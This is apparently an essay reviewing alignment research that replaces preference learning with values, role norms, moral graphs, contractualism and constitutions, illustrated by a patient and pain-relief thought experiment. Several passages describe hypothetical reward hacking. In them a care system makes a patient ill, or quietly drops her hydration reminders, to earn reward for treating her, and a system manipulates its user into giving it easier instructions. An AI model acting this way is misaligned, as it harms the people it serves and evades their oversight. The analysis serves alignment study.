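A nurse would know without a formula not to give the woman a kidney stone to widen her neighbour's options or to have some pain to relieve, because nurses are there to keep patients well. The woman asks for the drug because it stops the pain, and a day without pain serves that purpose at least as well. A learner that recorded her reason along with her choice would have no cause to look for more occasions to give her the drug.

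### Why people prefer what they prefer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a learner should try to learn those. A preference is a "thin" concept because it is only a ranking of one option above another. Health and honesty are "thick" concepts because calling something healthy or honest both describes and evaluates it. On this account, a person choosing between options judges them by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides.

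When the woman is well, she weighs security against comfort and keeps her savings, but in agony she would give them up for the drug. A learner that records only rankings would end up with two conflicting rankings of money. One that modelled the three steps could infer that she values security as much as ever, and that the pain changed how she weighed it.

Rankings also don't show where a preference came from. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

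Researchers rarely discuss any of this, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79% of the papers never defined values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility. However, the review drew its sample from work that cited four well-known papers on training AI assistants and learning from human feedback, which probably tilted the results towards preferences. Its reviewers also agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin, so the figure of 3% for thick accounts is unreliable.

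### Four assumptions and their replacements

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject four common assumptions:

| Assumption | Objection | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences | People make systematic mistakes, and no single scale fits all their values | Model people's limited time and attention, and the values behind their choices |
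| Rational agents maximise expected utility, so AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require one consistent ranking of everything | Systems that rank options only within a task or context |
| An AI system should maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences | Preferences change, conflict and depend on context | Standards that suit the system's role |
| An AI system for many people should maximise their combined preferences | Comparing people's preferences is contentious, and developers have little incentive to serve everyone impartially | Norms that the affected people negotiate |

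The second row is the most relevant to the relief example. If a system has a separate reward function for each context and adds up its rewards across contexts, it has an incentive to enter contexts with high rewards, for instance by persuading its user to give it easier instructions. If the contexts are "well" and "in pain", this system is the naive learner, which moves the woman from a context with a reward of 1 per step to one with a reward of 9.

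Under the proposed remedy, the system would compare two plans only if they pass through the same contexts at the same times. It could rank ways of helping her while she is well and ways of treating her while she is ill, but it would have no preference between keeping her well and making her ill, so it wouldn't need the situation constant. It would also have no reason to prevent a stone, and it might cause one by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

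### The norms of the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, puts the user's values ahead of a passing request when necessary, doesn't manipulate, and respects other people. RLHF already works a little like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

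A carer's role rules out deliberately causing the woman to develop a stone, however well the carer treats it afterwards. But the system could disguise the plan by no longer reminding her to drink water and waiting for a stone to form. A rule against injuring patients might not cover that omission, but the carer's role does, because looking after someone includes preventing harms that are easy to prevent. Other roles are less settled. For example, people disagree about whether a companion app may coax a lonely user to stay and chat.

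Designers may not have to spell out every such duty. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall an old worry that a cleaning robot would throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers. A language model can already distinguish the two, so its owner can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. It is more likely to fail by departing from its role, as when a user's deceptive prompt leads it to break its safety rules.

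But under the same theory, groups maintain norms through approval and disapproval, which can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. If the staff of a care home hold back painkillers until patients stop complaining, a system that learned the local norms would hold them back too. People also disapprove only of what they notice, and they may not notice a missing reminder.

### Thick models and the moral graph

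Edelman and colleagues want systems to use "thick models of value", which represent what values are for and how they relate to each other. Such a model limits what can count as a value without specifying which values are right. For example, it might exclude things people want only as a means, or require that a new value correct an error in an old one. If a user asks for help with "healthy living", an assistant with such a model might learn that they care about feeling lively and enjoying exercise, not about improving their blood test results.

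They also point out that choosing which preferences to ask about already takes some idea of what people value. In the relief example, a designer who already knew that health mattered would think to ask the woman whether she would rather not have a stone at all.

The most developed example is the moral graph, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman introduced in 2024. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response. To filter out slogans, the method defines values as criteria for choice that aren't merely a means to something else. Some participants began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" but, on reflection, paid attention to whether the girl could talk to trusted people with more life experience.

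Participants then look at pairs of values and judge whether moving from one to the other would make someone wiser in that situation. Each judgement becomes an arrow in a graph, and an algorithm finds the values that the group considers wisest. Developers can use these to write or select the AI's answers. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for a question about abortion, but it doesn't show that an AI system trained on the result would behave well.

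In the kidney stone case, participants would probably say that a carer should attend to fast relief when a patient is in pain, and to keeping her healthy when she is well. Both judgements are sensible, but they cover what to do within each situation, not whether the carer may move her from one to the other. Someone would have to ask the participants about that, just as someone had to ask the woman to compare two whole days. Their answer should then also cover the missing reminders, because a carer who attends to whether she stays healthy will notice that she isn't drinking.

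The interviews are vulnerable to pressure too. A captive may sincerely say that he values his kidnapper's kindness, which is neither a slogan nor a means to an end. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can also give fluent reasons for choices they never made. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell a user's own values from suggestions the user accepted. The same could happen in the moral graph interviews, which a language model conducts. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models in general as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

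### What would everyone agree to?

Contractualism is the view that people with different values should follow principles they would all accept under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, define a contract as an agreement that leaves each person better off than their best alternative, without deception, manipulation or coercion. One way to score an agreement is to multiply everyone's gains:

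mutual benefit = (gain to person 1) × (gain to person 2) × …

The formula measures each gain from what the person would have without an agreement. It only makes sense if everyone gains, since two losses multiply to a positive number. A healthy woman has 0 if left alone and −11 if she goes through pain followed by relief, so she would refuse that plan however much the company earned from it.

The formula does worse once she is ill. Suppose she faces two steps of untreated pain, worth −20, and a company can supply the drug at no cost, which would raise this to −2. If she pays a price that she and the company both value at p, she gains 18 − p and the company gains p:

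| Price | Her gain | Company's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 65 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | **81** |
| 15 | 3 | 15 | 45 |

Under the best agreement by this measure, she pays half the value of her relief, so she pays more when her pain is worse. That condition doesn't help, because nobody has coerced her. If she is already owed the drug, she starts from −2 and any price would leave her worse off, so she gets it free. As with the tug and the sinking ship, we have to decide what she is owed before we can reach a fair answer.

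Real negotiations are slow, so Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems approximate them. A system could follow a simple rule in ordinary cases and, in unusual cases with more at stake, simulate what the affected people would agree to. They tested this by prompting four models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, in different ways. In the cases used to develop the prompts, a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. Hank shouldn't smash all the windows for under $20, but he should stick a few plastic forks in the lawn for over $1 million, because the neighbour would happily agree in return for a share.

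The main test had 240 cases about AI agents, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague is unreachable. In half of them, the correct answer was to break a rule. Models that followed rules used little computation but often got these cases wrong. Models that simulated bargaining were nearly perfect on both halves but used the most computation, and models that chose between the two methods fell in between. However, the researchers had defined the correct answer as the one that brought mutual benefit, and the bargaining prompt told models to look for exactly that. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can follow the method, but they don't show that the method gives morally correct answers.

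Simulated bargaining is good at detecting harm presented as help. The woman would obviously not agree to lose her reminders so that the system could treat the resulting stone. But the simulation depends on an accurate account of her values. If it uses the values inferred by the naive learner, the simulated woman agrees to the stone. A fixed rule against hurting patients would have protected her from that mistake, although it might not have stopped the system from removing her reminders.

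Someone also has to choose who takes part in the negotiation, whether it is simulated or real. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the people most at risk of harm, who often know most about it, and in some disagreements giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Patients should negotiate a care system's rules while they are well, because a patient who needs the drug now can't hold out for better terms.

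### Written constitutions and specifications

AI companies already use written principles. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, including a 2026 version, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. Levine and colleagues describe how Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses such a document. A model criticises and revises its own answers using the constitution, and developers train it on the revisions. They then sample new answers, evaluate them against the constitution, and use the results to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. In another method, deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about written policies before it answers.

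A principle as simple as "be harmless" forbids giving the woman a stone, and a capable model would probably apply it to the missing reminders too. If she asks for a salty dinner, however, being helpful conflicts with being harmless, and it is less clear what the model should do. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. "Be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Revising the principles can also cause new problems. If developers added "but be safe" after an accident, the model might refuse to give any medical advice. Adding "never cause pain" would rule out the kidney stone, but also injections and physiotherapy.

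These are good examples of what can go wrong, but the paper doesn't measure how often such failures occur or show that thick models avoid them. Any rule needs interpretation. Levine and colleagues give the example of an "emergency vehicles only" sign. An ordinary car carrying medical staff to an emergency can probably go in, and an ambulance driver making a social visit probably shouldn't. People work this out from the purpose of the rule, so a constitution that explains its purposes should handle disguised harm better than a list of prohibitions would.

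Training can also fail to teach the reward model what the constitution says. The constitution may condemn upsetting people in order to comfort them, but a reward model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt could still score every reply to an upset person too highly. Developers could reduce this risk by also applying the constitution to whole conversations.

### Do models learn the value or the surface pattern?

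The woman takes the drug only when she is in pain, so her record fits two explanations equally well: she likes the drug, or she wants the pain to stop. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tested how language models resolve this kind of ambiguity. The researchers showed each model a user's past choices, in which a moral value always came with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the writing styles and asked the model whether the user would choose the informal agent that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

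Across nine models and more than 100,000 trials, the models followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing them 40 examples instead of a handful made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the superficial features when reasoning.

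The test is deliberately extreme. The examples never show whether the user cares about harm or formality, so a model that picks formality hasn't made a logical mistake. People could tell which values the options expressed, but the researchers didn't report how people would do on the models' task. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind those of late 2026. Still, the result suggests we shouldn't assume that a model will find the right reason behind a choice by itself. Models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to struggle with inferring those values.

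Developers could adapt the same design to check whether a care system distinguishes wanting the drug from wanting to be free of pain, by having it predict whether the woman would rather be well without the drug or ill with it.

### Can people correct what a system has learned?

A system could also show people what it has inferred and let them correct it. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model listed reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas or films, then condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. There were two experiments, one on dilemmas and one on films, each with about 450 people who made 20 choices apiece. After each choice, some people saw three of the system's inferences, such as that they love emotional films, and could keep each one, delete it or change its strength.

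The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the accuracy of predictions about choices the system hadn't seen. The first row compares the named dimensions with ten random ones, and the other two show the gain from adding people's corrections to the named dimensions.

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using named dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or deleting inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
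| Changing the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices. But people preferred the corrected summary of their film tastes even when keeping or deleting inferences hadn't improved the predictions. Someone's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

If the system told the woman "You love strong painkillers", she would want to reply "only when I'm in pain", but these controls would only let her delete or weaken the statement. Either change could make the system slower to treat her. If it asked her about the statement while she was in agony, she would probably just agree.

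### Reasons to keep using preferences

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) still uses preferences, but recommends constraining them with rules that most people accept instead of copying them directly from behaviour. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. These rules would remove some careless answers, but they wouldn't rule out the naive learner's scores of 9, 2 and 0, which are consistent with each other.

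The paper also suggests acting on the rankings that everyone in a group shares. If the group is the woman's healthy and ill selves, this resembles the "unambiguously desirable" objective. The system would have good reason to treat her and none to make her ill, but her ill self could block a plan to prevent a stone.

Most of the alternatives still depend partly on preferences. Levine and colleagues measure mutual benefit by people's preferences or welfare, and the moral graph's main result is that participants approved of it. Preferences can also reveal harms that no principle was written to address, as when a patient asks the system to stop a treatment that everyone expected to be painless.

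Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep preferences as evidence about what people value, and object only to making them the target of alignment. A system that followed the norms of a good carer would still have to learn from its patients how much drowsiness they will accept in exchange for pain relief. For example, it could not have inferred from those norms that Freud would rather be in torment than unable to think clearly.
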